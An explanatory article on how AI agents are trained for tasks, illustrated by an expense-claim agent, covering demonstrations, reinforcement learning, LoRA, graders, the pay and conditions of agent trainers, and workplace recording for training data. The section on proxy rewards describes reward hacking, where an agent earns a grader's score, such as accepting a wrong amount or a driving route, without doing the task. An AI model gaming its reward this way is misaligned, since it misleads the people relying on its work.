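# Training AI agents for specific tasks: what agent trainers do, and how demonstrations and feedback shape what agents do

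## What does it mean to train an AI agent for a task?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions and reading their results. Training an agent for a task means changing the model so that it more often takes actions that complete the task. People called agent trainers do much of this work. They demonstrate tasks, write practice tasks and the checks that score them, or review and correct an agent's attempts. Some help an AI developer train a general model on a wide range of jobs. Others adapt an existing model to one job, such as looking up figures in a firm's spreadsheets.

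### From language model to agent

Most agents start as a large language model, a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Those probabilities are determined by the model's weights, which are usually billions of numbers. On its own, the model can only produce text. It becomes an agent when a program around it supplies tools (a browser, a mouse and keyboard, a search function), executes the commands the model writes, and feeds back the results.

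The model receives an observation, such as a screenshot of a web page, and writes an action, often after some reasoning. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the context, which is the full input the model uses to produce its next action. The cycle repeats until the model writes an action that ends the task. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces this loop to a prompting method called ReAct.

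Suppose an agent files expense reports for a firm's staff. It reads a receipt, enters the amount, picks a category, attaches the receipt and submits the claim. The firm also requires claims above $250 to go to a manager. For a $64.20 lunch, a good run looks like this.

| Step | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The instruction to file a receipt, and an empty claim form | Open the receipt |
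| 2 | The receipt, with a total of $64.20 | Type 64.20 into the amount field |
| 3 | The form with the amount filled in | Choose "Meals" from the category list |
| 4 | The form with amount and category | Attach the image of the receipt |
| 5 | The complete form, with the buttons "Submit" and "Send to manager" | Click "Submit" |

A trajectory is the full record of such a run, with the instruction, observations and actions in order. The actions come from the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each next action in each situation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows the idea from reinforcement learning and describes the policy as a function from situations to actions, stored in the network's weights. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual notation, π(a | s), for the probability of action a in situation s. At step 3,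 the expense agent's policy might give "Meals" a probability of 0.80, "Entertainment" 0.15, and all other actions the remaining 0.05. Because the program draws actions according to these probabilities, two runs on the same receipt can differ. At step 5, a good policy gives nearly all the probability to "Submit" when the amount is $64.20 and to "Send to manager" when it is $310.

The environment is the real or simulated software in which the agent acts during training. For the expense agent, it would probably be a copy of the firm's portal with invented employees and receipts. A grader scores each attempt. The grader can be a test program that inspects the finished claim, a person, or another model that applies a rubric (a written list of criteria). Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, count office workflows among the main growth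 areas for such environments, and give filing an expense report as one example.

Real claims take far more than five steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, includes a traveller's expense claim for a conference and a talk. The account codes are in a policy document, the amounts in emails, the matching charges in a bank account and the employee number in an old expense report. One receipt lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total that belongs on the form. An agent took 493 steps across five applications to complete and submit the claim. It scored 0.76 out of 1 because the claim had the wrong location for some daily allowances and lacked a few images. Overall, the best model in the June 2026 tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

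### Instructions, demonstrations and scored attempts

A firm that wants the expense agent to follow its rules can write them down, show the agent how to file a claim, or let it try and then score its attempts. Hu and colleagues divide the research in the same way. These approaches differ mainly in how they affect the model's weights.

Written instructions go into the prompt, the text that the model receives at the start of a task. They change the policy's input but not the model's weights, so nothing remains in the model after the run. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) reproduces a purchasing procedure that suits this approach. The procedure is to confirm that the expense is under $250, then ask the manager of the purchasing department for approval. If the firm lowers its limit to $200, somebody edits one line and the next run starts with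 the new rule. However, the model has to process the instructions again on every run, and Hu and colleagues also report slower responses and less stable performance on long tasks.

Demonstrations do change the weights. A demonstration is a trajectory, made by a person or a stronger model, for the agent to copy. The idea is older than language models. In the late 1980s, the ALVINN network learned to steer a van from recordings of a human driver. For the expense agent, a trainer files several hundred claims while software records what is on the screen and what she does next. Supervised fine-tuning then trains an existing model further on these records, gradually adjusting its weights so that her action becomes more probable in each recorded situation. Afterwards the agent can pick "Meals" for a lunch without an instruction about lunches in the prompt. But the agent does not act during this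 training, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it therefore never observes the consequences of its own mistakes.

With scored attempts, the agent files the claims itself. It works through the same receipt several times in the environment, the grader scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make the actions in the better attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the agent the right click at step 3. But Barber and Denain explain that the model learns nothing if all the attempts fail or all succeed, and several of their interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning can work with a single good trajectory, so it is more practical where good trajectories are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

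Hu and colleagues expect working systems to combine all of these methods. An expense agent could learn to use the portal from demonstrations, improve through scored attempts, and still read the current limit from its prompt.

### Changing every weight or adding a few

Neither demonstrations nor scored attempts determine which of the model's weights should change. Full fine-tuning can change all of them, but the training program must store several extra numbers for each weight, and it usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model does.

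The common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA uses

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A a single row, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers. Their product is as large as W and can nudge every entry in it, but only in one fixed pattern. A higher rank adds more patterns. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by an AI company, rank 1 adds about 3 million numbers to a model with 8 billion weights. The added part, or adapter, is small enough for one server to hold many of them on top of a single base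 model: one for expense claims, say, and another for invoices.

Whether such a small change is enough depends on how much the model has to learn. In these experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium sets of demonstrations but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines had expected this, because every word of a demonstration carries information, while a scored attempt provides roughly one bit, which records whether the attempt was good or bad. A run of 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides about 320,000 bits, far fewer than the 3 million numbers available to store them. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, also finds LoRA competitive in reinforcement learning.

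The evidence for LoRA is less favourable when training uses demonstrations. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a comparison that used the same training procedure for both methods and repeated each run 10 to 20 times. LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points lower on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. Differences in set-up may explain some of the disagreement. Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) separately for each method, and found that LoRA needs one about ten times higher. It also found that LoRA does worse when the adapters cover only the attention layers, as LoRA's inventors had recommended. For most firms, a gap of a point or two would matter little compared with the saving in hardware.

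Even when the two methods score equally, the resulting models differ. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. In one case measured in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that a model trained with LoRA forgets less of what it knew before. That may matter more than one more point of accuracy to a firm whose expense agent must also answer ordinary questions from staff.

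### When a firm would fine-tune at all

An AI agent often doesn't need training for a specific task. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers, recommends writing tests first, then prompts, and fine-tuning only for some uses. Most of the advantages it lists for fine-tuning over prompting alone are practical. Developers can provide more examples than fit in one request, use shorter prompts that cost less, and avoid repeating sensitive data in each request. They may also be able to replace a large model with a smaller, faster one.

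The last of these persuaded Ramp, a company that sells expense software. Its spreadsheet agent was using 17.8% of its tool calls to find the right cells. *Building Fast & Accurate Agents with Prime-RL Post Training* (Geist and Brown, 2026) describes how Ramp and the training company Prime Intellect trained a small open model from the Qwen family to do this search. They used no demonstrations. The model made eight attempts at each question about an invented workbook, and a program scored them mainly on whether the final answer exactly matched the known one. After 100 training steps, which took about 26 hours, accuracy had risen by 10 percentage points. The small model beat Claude Opus 4.6, a large general model, by about 4 points and ran as fast as a much lighter model. These are the companies' own figures, from test questions in the same synthetic set and with extended reasoning switched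 off for every model. They show what training can do for one narrow job, but they don't show that small models have caught up in general.

Geist and Brown say this job was chosen because it was narrow, came up often, had to be fast, and had answers that a program could check. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, describe a similar case with searching program code. They report that their small models find the relevant passages as well as leading coding models do, in about a tenth of the time.

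Ramp handles expense rules differently. Its *Policy Agent Overview* describes a product that reviews claims by looking up the customer's written policy and citing the passage it relies on, while human reviewers make the final decision. Looking up the rules seems better than training them into the model's weights, because spending limits vary between customers and can change overnight. Navigating a spreadsheet is better suited to training because it stays much the same.

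Firms also have fewer places to fine-tune models than before. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and its remaining active customers will no longer be able to start training jobs from 6 January 2027. Firms can still fine-tune open models such as Qwen.

### Why the training signal is only a stand-in

The firm wants a correct claim to reach the right person. Supervised fine-tuning trains the agent to imitate recorded actions, and reinforcement learning trains it to get high scores. The actions and scores are substitutes for what the firm wants. They match it most of the time, but many of the failures of trained agents begin in cases where they don't.

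Suppose every claim the trainer demonstrated was below $250, so each trajectory ends with a click on "Submit". A policy that always submits fits those records exactly as well as one that checks the amount first. Good demonstrations can also go out of date. In a test case from *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a supervisor asks an accounts-payable assistant to register a payment of 86,400 and to approve it if it is within her limit. The main table of limits allows her 100,000, but a notice issued four days before the request cut that to 50,000. The assistant should therefore register the payment, leave it unapproved and refer it to the finance manager. Training an agent on last month's approvals would favour approving the payment.

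Scores have the same weakness. The grader's score, called the proxy reward, can differ from the true reward, which is whether the agent did the task as intended. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a web form that appears to go through while the agent learns nothing about whether each field was right. A grader that checks only for the confirmation page would give full marks to a claim for $642.00 instead of $64.20, and training would make that behaviour more likely. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a similar problem in a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a grader that checks only the points along the way would also accept a driving route. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns the score without doing the task as intended. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities of a good environment.

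Graders can also mark good work down. In another *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent noticed that a financial certificate fell short of the required amount, asked the user about it, checked the corrected certificate and submitted the application. It still lost marks because the grader converted entries to a standard form incorrectly. If that score had been used in training, it would have counted against a careful attempt.

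Instructions in a prompt can be incomplete too, but anyone can read them and see what is missing. After training, the rule is spread across the weights, and people have to infer it from what the agent does. During training, trainers can make the agent more likely to learn the intended rule by demonstrating claims above and below the limit, or by having the grader check the amount, category and recipient as well as the confirmation page. This takes a lot of work. *OSWorld 2.0* uses an average of 27 separate checks per task, and two people and several AI agents still worked through each task to look for faults in the scoring.

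## Who are the agent trainers, and what do they do?

Some agent trainers are doctors and lawyers who turn cases from their own work into practice tasks. Others earn $20 an hour inventing puzzles for an agent that browses the web. Many are contractors whom AI developers find through brokers. The developers also use their own engineers, and start-ups build training environments. At least one large company has recorded its ordinary staff working at their computers.

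### From an idea to a training item

A task can pass through several people before a developer trains on it. One of them may be a trainer who looks for tasks that an agent, such as the expense agent, will get wrong. Matrices' *Computer Use Agent Trainer* (2025), an advert for remote contract work, describes this job. The trainer makes up tasks, watches agents fail at them, writes down exactly what went wrong, and designs unusual cases that are hard even for good agents. Applicants with experience of breaking software, training animals or teaching have an advantage.

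The expense trainer tests the agent on a few receipts and notices that it copies the total of a hotel bill even when the total includes personal purchases. She makes up a bill for $286.40 that includes $41.50 from the minibar, and a policy that doesn't cover minibar purchases. The correct claim is $244.90, which is below the $250 limit and doesn't need a manager's approval. An agent that copies the total will enter the wrong amount and send the claim to a manager unnecessarily. So far she has produced an instruction and a starting state: the bill, the policy, an invented employee and an empty form.

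Trainers who work on chatbots look for failures too. A Spanish mathematician who works through Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, describes his routine in La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*. He often gets a topic and has to write a prompt that leads the model to make an error in at least one of its two answers. Then he scores both answers on the project's criteria, such as accuracy and format, and picks the better one.

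Someone also has to define success. For the hotel bill, an engineer can write a short program to grade the result. A simple program can't grade the quality of a financial analysis, so trainers write rubrics for that kind of work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese account of the business, describes a project that a former journalist with the pseudonym Katya joined at Mercor, a large broker. Several hundred people there were writing questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal, and each task took hours.

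The trainer may then record a demonstration, which the developer can use for training or keep as a reference solution. The demonstration is weak evidence that the task is fair, because the trainer already knows the answer.

A second trainer therefore solves the task blind, using only the instruction and the files. This matters most when the agent fails every attempt, since the task may be impossible rather than hard. One founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero is a warning sign unless another annotator has solved the task blind. In the hotel case, the second trainer files $241.58. She has also taken off $3.32 of tax on the minibar, and the policy doesn't mention tax. The first trainer adds a sentence that excludes the tax and corrects the amount in the grader. A third person then solves the task blind and also gets $241.58.

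The agent then makes its attempts, and a reviewer reads the trajectories. She gives each one a verdict and notes where it went wrong. For example, the agent may have opened the policy but never scrolled down to the part about hotels. A trainer who corrects steps also replaces the wrong action, typing 286.40, with the right one and lets the agent carry on, which produces a repaired trajectory. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned interest in environments that let researchers inspect and change trajectories in this way. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wants to get such corrections from ordinary work. In a memo quoted in Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), he looked forward to agents that "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene".

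Finally, a reviewer checks the other trainers' work. She confirms that the answer follows from the documents, that the grader accepts the reference solution and rejects $286.40, and that a person did the work. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that it is hard to know that contractors aren't "just using LLMs". If the item passes, the developer receives the instruction, the starting files, the grader and the recorded solution. Several environment builders said this checking, rather than finding experts, limits their growth.

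### Brokers, laboratories and start-ups

Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake used to sell mainly human-labelled data, and now also sell environments. A founder told Barber and Denain that the companies' main attraction is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a laboratory can hire. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform that matched technology firms with engineers abroad. According to 凤凰网, it changed its business because so many AI developers asked for specialists to produce training data.

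The broker Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. It also claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, who must first get through a video interview with an AI avatar, according to the Turkish news site bianet. Outlier, another broker, claims to have more than 900,000 registered experts in 52 countries and to have paid out over $600 million in total. That averages less than $700 per person, which means many of them can have done only a little work.

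Laboratories are also moving more of this work in-house. Doing so lets them avoid the brokers' margins and keep their training priorities secret, and they already employ experts in fields such as AI research. Meta has gone furthest. According to The State of AI, a website that relays Business Insider's reporting, the company moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into a unit that writes coding puzzles and other problems its models can't yet solve. Most learned of the move from an unexpected email and had to join the unit or leave the company. Meta later made the work voluntary. Reuters had reported in April that "strong" engineers were moving into the unit, but it didn't give the 6,500 figure.

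Specialised start-ups build many of the environments, including copies of well-known websites and office programs. The companies that make the original software know its unusual cases better, and some now work directly with AI laboratories. Benchling, which makes software for biologists, has a partnership with Anthropic, and Shopify and Stripe have partnerships with OpenAI for shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help to build environments or tasks, but the details aren't public.

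### What the tasks cost

In interviews Barber and Denain published in early 2026, several of the 18 people they heard from said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000. For a copy of a website, Barber and Denain cite a price of about $20,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complicated as Slack. Two founders said a customer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, and a founder described contracts of seven figures a quarter.

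These figures are rough recollections from people in a secretive market, but they are consistent with the work involved. If the hotel task took ten hours of work in total at $50 an hour, the labour alone would cost $500. Training on it costs more. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing per task, so a faulty task bought for $200 could waste twelve times its price.

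A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many sellers of environments have an AI model write a buggy copy of a website, and that a large number of these environments are useless.

### What the trainers earn

Published rates run from $7.50 to $400 an hour, and most of the high ones come from adverts or from the brokers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports rates that Bloomberg found in adverts. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* gives Mercor's own figures. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports rates that Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale, found on Outlier. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, instead uses a survey that asked 160 data workers in the United States what they earned.

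| Work | Hourly pay | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyers | up to $400 | Advertised, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| US doctors on Outlier | up to $180 | Advertised, November 2026 | Infobae |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | Advertised, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| All AI training jobs at Mercor | $105 on average | Mercor's own figure | CBS News |
| Generalists at Mercor | $50 | Advertised | CBS News |
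| Trainers of web agents | $20 | Advertised, December 2025 | Matrices |
| US data workers | $15 (median) | Reported by workers, 2025 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Swahili-language work in Tanzania | up to $12.50 | Advertised, November 2026 | Infobae |
| Tagalog-language work in the Philippines | up to $7.50 | Advertised, November 2026 | Infobae |

Part of the spread in pay reflects qualifications and country, but platforms also offer very different rates for similar work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's running count, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, the range was from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge.

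An hourly rate is a poor guide to income because few platforms guarantee hours. Mercor claims to pay its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. That averages about $133 each a day, or an hour and a quarter of work at Mercor's stated average rate. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, studied 35 Europeans who worked on Outlier and found that they earned an average of €1,214 a month. A few made more than €4,000, while others made barely €100. Many of the 35 relied on the platform for at least 70% of their income.

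### Time limits, changing rules and secrecy

The union's survey is the largest source on working conditions, but it covers data workers in general, including people who rate search results, not just agent trainers. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for this time. More than half of those with a set time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

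Specialists on higher rates told journalists much the same. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for New York Magazine, and nearly all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended, and days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

bianet spoke to a communications specialist it calls Victoria, whose client sharply cut the time for each task while her broker withheld pay for work that ran over. The workforce tripled, and she went from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. The rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. An unclear rubric is a practical problem as well as an irritation: if the rule on minibar tax changes on Tuesday and half the trainers hear about it on Thursday, the same claim will get two different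 scores.

Projects can also end without warning. Katya's stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. Vermes's *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* describes a philosophy specialist who lost a $55-an-hour contract after two weeks. Deniz, another bianet interviewee, had worked for Yandex for two years when he and a team of 30 learned by email that their project was over.

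Most trainers know little about what they are building. Katya's managers referred to the AI developer only as "the client". Job adverts usually leave out the developer's name too, and workers sign non-disclosure agreements. This secrecy protects the developer's plans, but it also keeps trainers from learning who will use the agent, and knowing that might help them choose realistic tasks.

The platforms, by contrast, collect a lot of information about the trainers. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in four European countries. Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that the complaints allege up to 19 trackers follow workers on Outlier and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of a whole work session.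 Scale AI didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

Several disputes have reached the courts. Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California, but denied breaking the law. Up to about $4.2 million of that would go to lawyers. The judge had not ruled on final approval by 17 November 2026. In Texas, a lawsuit accuses Mercor of wrongly treating lawyers, doctors and engineers as independent contractors and of deducting hours before paying them. Mercor also faces class actions from April 2026 over a security breach at another company. The breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers.

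Other trainers like the work. Robin Palmer, a screenwriter who spends 30 hours a week on it through Mercor, told CBS News that it is almost like teaching a student who keeps improving. Mike Prokop, an anaesthetist, thinks expert input is essential to stop models from presenting false claims as facts, and doesn't expect them to take his job. Brett Brosseit, a lawyer who trains models through Handshake, thinks it will help him adapt as his profession changes. Even Katya enjoyed her first project and its pay.

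None of these groups is a representative sample. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a union, and a broker's satisfied contractors more willing to appear on television. The brokers do have some evidence of continuing demand. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, reproduces an unsolicited email inviting Horgan to write prompts and grade answers for Mercor.

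AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that workers' lack of control over their work leads to riskier AI systems. Their figures show that many workers feel rushed and poorly prepared but don't include a count of errors in the data, so the effect on quality is an inference, though a reasonable one. Workers told DiPLab that Outlier had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, which allows about seven minutes per task without any sleep.

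### People recorded at work and at home

All of these trainers know that they are producing training data and get paid for it. In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US staff's computers to collect demonstrations from people doing their normal jobs. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work programs and took occasional screenshots. According to a memo seen by Reuters, Meta's models did poorly at actions such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Meta promised to use the data only for training models and not for assessing staff. At the time, the company was also preparing to lay off 10% of its workforce.

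Employees couldn't opt out at first. Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026) reports that by early June, more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the programme, and Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. An engineer then discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, which reportedly included private conversations and performance records. Meta suspended the programme on 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). The company found no sign at the time that employees had improperly accessed the data.

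It is unclear what Meta got from the recordings. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* relays two July statements reported by Business Insider. A manager told staff that Meta hadn't used the data to train its latest models, while Bosworth called the data more useful than expected. Both could be true if researchers had only tested the data, but Meta hasn't explained. The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures. Meta has since promised to make participation optional if it restarts the programme, which it had not done by late October, according to the newsletter *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*.

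Laws on such recording differ between countries. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, told Reuters that no US federal law limits the surveillance of workers, and that state laws at most require employers to inform them. Valerio De Stefano, who studies labour law in Toronto, thinks European law would probably prohibit what Meta did.

Developers can also buy records that already exist. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* describes six-figure offers to companies for their internal messages and documents, sometimes with 48 hours to decide. The employees who wrote them may get nothing and may never learn of the sale. The data company Micro1 announced in October that it would spend $1 billion on such records over 12 months. After Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May, Google won an auction for its archive of about 100 million emails and 500 million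 chat messages with a bid of $10 million, and Micro1 then bid $12.5 million. More than 120 US lawmakers urged Google and Spirit to protect former employees' privacy, and Google replied that an independent company would exclude personal information or remove identifying details. Old emails could show the expense agent why a manager turned down a claim, but they wouldn't contain the clicks needed to file one.

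Robots need demonstrations of physical movement, so companies pay people to film themselves at home. The Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* describes one of these workers, Salvador Arciga, who straps a phone to his head and narrates while he cleans his kitchen. He gets $80 for two hours of footage of tasks that each last between two and 15 minutes. Instawork, the firm that hired him, gives its workers scripts. Its competitor Sunain prefers natural behaviour, such as leaving the stove to turn off a tap, because a robot in a home will have to switch between tasks too. Sunain counts 25,000 contributors in 30 countries, though some of them supply only voice or text. At Chinese state-owned centres, people instead operate the robots while wearing virtual-reality headsets.

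Critics call this work exploitative and badly paid, especially because the robots may replace human workers. Azzam and Samra Ahmed, a couple in Pasadena who earned $1,200 each by recording their chores, compare it to "getting paid for breathing". But they don't get paid for every video. Reviewers rejected one cooking video because steam blocked the view, and the couple have avoided steamy dishes since. If other contributors do the same, the robots will have few examples of boiling pots to learn from.

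## How does a recorded demonstration become something a model can learn from?

When the expense trainer files a claim with a recorder running, she produces a video and a long log of mouse and keyboard events. Before a model can learn from these, they have to be turned into a list of situations, each paired with one action in a form the model could output.

Early projects avoided much of the difficulty of turning recordings into actions a model could imitate. In 2021, OpenAI trained WebGPT to look up answers by copying people who used a text-based browser with only a few commands. Each command was already such an action. For Video PreTraining, a 2022 project, OpenAI had many online videos of people playing Minecraft but no record of the keys they pressed. The researchers logged the key presses for a much smaller set of videos, trained a model to infer key presses from the picture, and used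 that model to label the rest.

An ordinary office computer has no short list of commands. Most companies keep their methods for training computer-use agents secret, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) published their full method in *OpenCUA*, along with the recording tool, much of the data and the trained models.

### From mouse movements to actions

The OpenCUA recorder runs in the background on the annotator's own computer. It stores a video of the screen, every mouse and keyboard signal, and the accessibility tree, which lists the buttons, fields and labels on the screen. The annotator then reviews the recording, edits it if necessary, and uploads it with an instruction that describes the goal.

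A typical task produces thousands of low-level events. Fixed rules merge them into a dozen kinds of action that an agent can also perform. For example, the rules would shorten part of an expense claim like this:

| What the trainer does | What the recorder logs | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks the amount field | Many pointer positions, a button press and a release | One click at a position |
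| Types 241.58 | A press and a release for each of six characters | One action that types "241.58" |
| Copies her employee number | Presses and releases of two keys | One Ctrl+C |
| Reads down the policy | A series of wheel signals | One scroll with the total distance |

After this reduction, an average task has 18.6 actions, about 60% of them clicks.

Each action also needs a matching picture of the screen. In the frame at the moment of the click, the pointer is already on the "Submit" button, so a model could learn to click wherever the pointer is. That rule would fit the recordings perfectly but be useless in practice. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues go back to the moment before the mouse began to move and take the last visibly different frame before that. They also add a final frame with an action that ends the task, so that the model learns when to stop.

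At each step, the model receives the instruction, short descriptions of its earlier actions and, by default, three screenshots. In tests, three screenshots worked much better than one, while five added little and made the input about 3,000 tokens longer. (Tokens are the small pieces into which a model divides its input and output.)

### How reviewers check the tasks

The resulting dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks from more than 140 applications and 190 websites. Annotators chose programs from a list and made up their own tasks, since someone who has never used Photoshop can't demonstrate it well. Wang and colleagues asked for more than 15 steps per task and rejected tasks with fewer than five. Reviewers then marked each task as rejected, ok, good or excellent, depending on how clear its goal was and how much variety and complexity it added.

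Team members and an AI model also checked the tasks for private information and rejected any that contained it. The model sometimes wrongly flagged a task because a password field was visible, even though nobody had typed in it.

A demonstration could pass these checks even if it contained mistakes. Earlier projects had asked annotators for flawless recordings, but Wang and colleagues point out that such recordings never show an agent how to notice and correct an error. Whether a model can learn from a mistake without copying it depends on what supervised fine-tuning computes.

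### What the training loss measures

Supervised fine-tuning works by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the model finds the demonstrated actions improbable. For one demonstration, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where aₜ is the demonstrated action at step t, hₜ is everything the model has received up to that point, and π is the policy. The logarithm is the natural one, and Σ adds up the steps. The MiroMind Team's *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), which describes an agent for research on the web, gives the same formula but includes the agent's written reasoning in what the model has to reproduce.

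Take three steps from the hotel claim, in which the trainer leaves out the minibar and its tax. The probabilities here are invented.

| Demonstrated action | Probability before training | −log | Probability after training | −log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll to the hotel rules | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Type 241.58 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Click "Submit" | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
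| Loss | | 5.30 | | 0.84 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.005 before training and 0.432 after. These are the chances that the model picks all three demonstrated actions when it is given the recorded screen at each step. When the agent acts alone, it is given the screens that result from its own actions instead, and its errors can build up.

Training makes the largest corrections to the demonstrated actions that the model considers least likely. The network gives every option a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training raises the demonstrated action's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the action's current probability. At the start, 1 − p is 0.95 for typing 241.58 and 0.50 for clicking "Submit". By the end, these values have fallen to 0.40 and 0.10. An action usually consists of several tokens, and the same sum runs over all of them.

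The loss counts only the recorded action as correct, although pressing Tab may be just as good as clicking the next field. When Wang and colleagues turned 100 recorded tasks into an offline test, they handled this by listing several acceptable actions for each step by hand. During training, differences between trainers partly solve the problem. If 80 of 100 trainers file a client lunch under "Meals" and 20 under "Entertainment", the loss is lowest when the policy gives those categories probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. This is fine if the firm accepts both, but if "Entertainment" is wrong, the agent learns to make that mistake in a fifth of such claims.

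The loss covers only what the agent has to produce. Receipts, web pages and error messages stay in hₜ, so the model reads them, but training doesn't score it on predicting them. Researchers call this masking. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* uses it, as does *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project on agents that call software tools. Without masking, a policy document of 2,000 tokens would outweigh a click of ten tokens in the loss. Training would also teach the model to invent receipts and confirmation messages when it should wait for the real ones.

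Masking also makes flawed demonstrations usable, because the model can learn to correct a mistake without learning to make it. Suppose the trainer first types 286.40, notices the minibar charge and replaces the amount. Training leaves the first entry out of the loss, so the wrong amount doesn't become more probable. But the entry remains in the history when the model learns the next action, which is to select the field and type 241.58.

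In OpenCUA, a language model compares the screens before and after each action to find flawed steps, and explains what went wrong. This should work well for a click that missed its button. It is harder to notice when someone enters a wrong but plausible amount, and the agent will learn any mistake that the checking model misses.

### Why bare actions were not enough

Wang and colleagues first trained an agent on about 27,000 trajectories that contained only screens and actions. It completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, the predecessor of the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. A likely reason for the low score is that the recordings show what a person did but not why. For example, the action that types 241.58 doesn't show that the trainer had subtracted two items from the bill.

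The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing reasoning. For each step, it received the goal, the earlier actions, the screenshots and the person's action. A red marker and an enlarged image showed where she had clicked. Claude wrote a description of the screen, a thought and a short statement of the action. For the hotel claim, the thought might be that the minibar and its tax must be subtracted from the bill. Claude could also use the thought to review the previous step, point out an error and plan what to do next.

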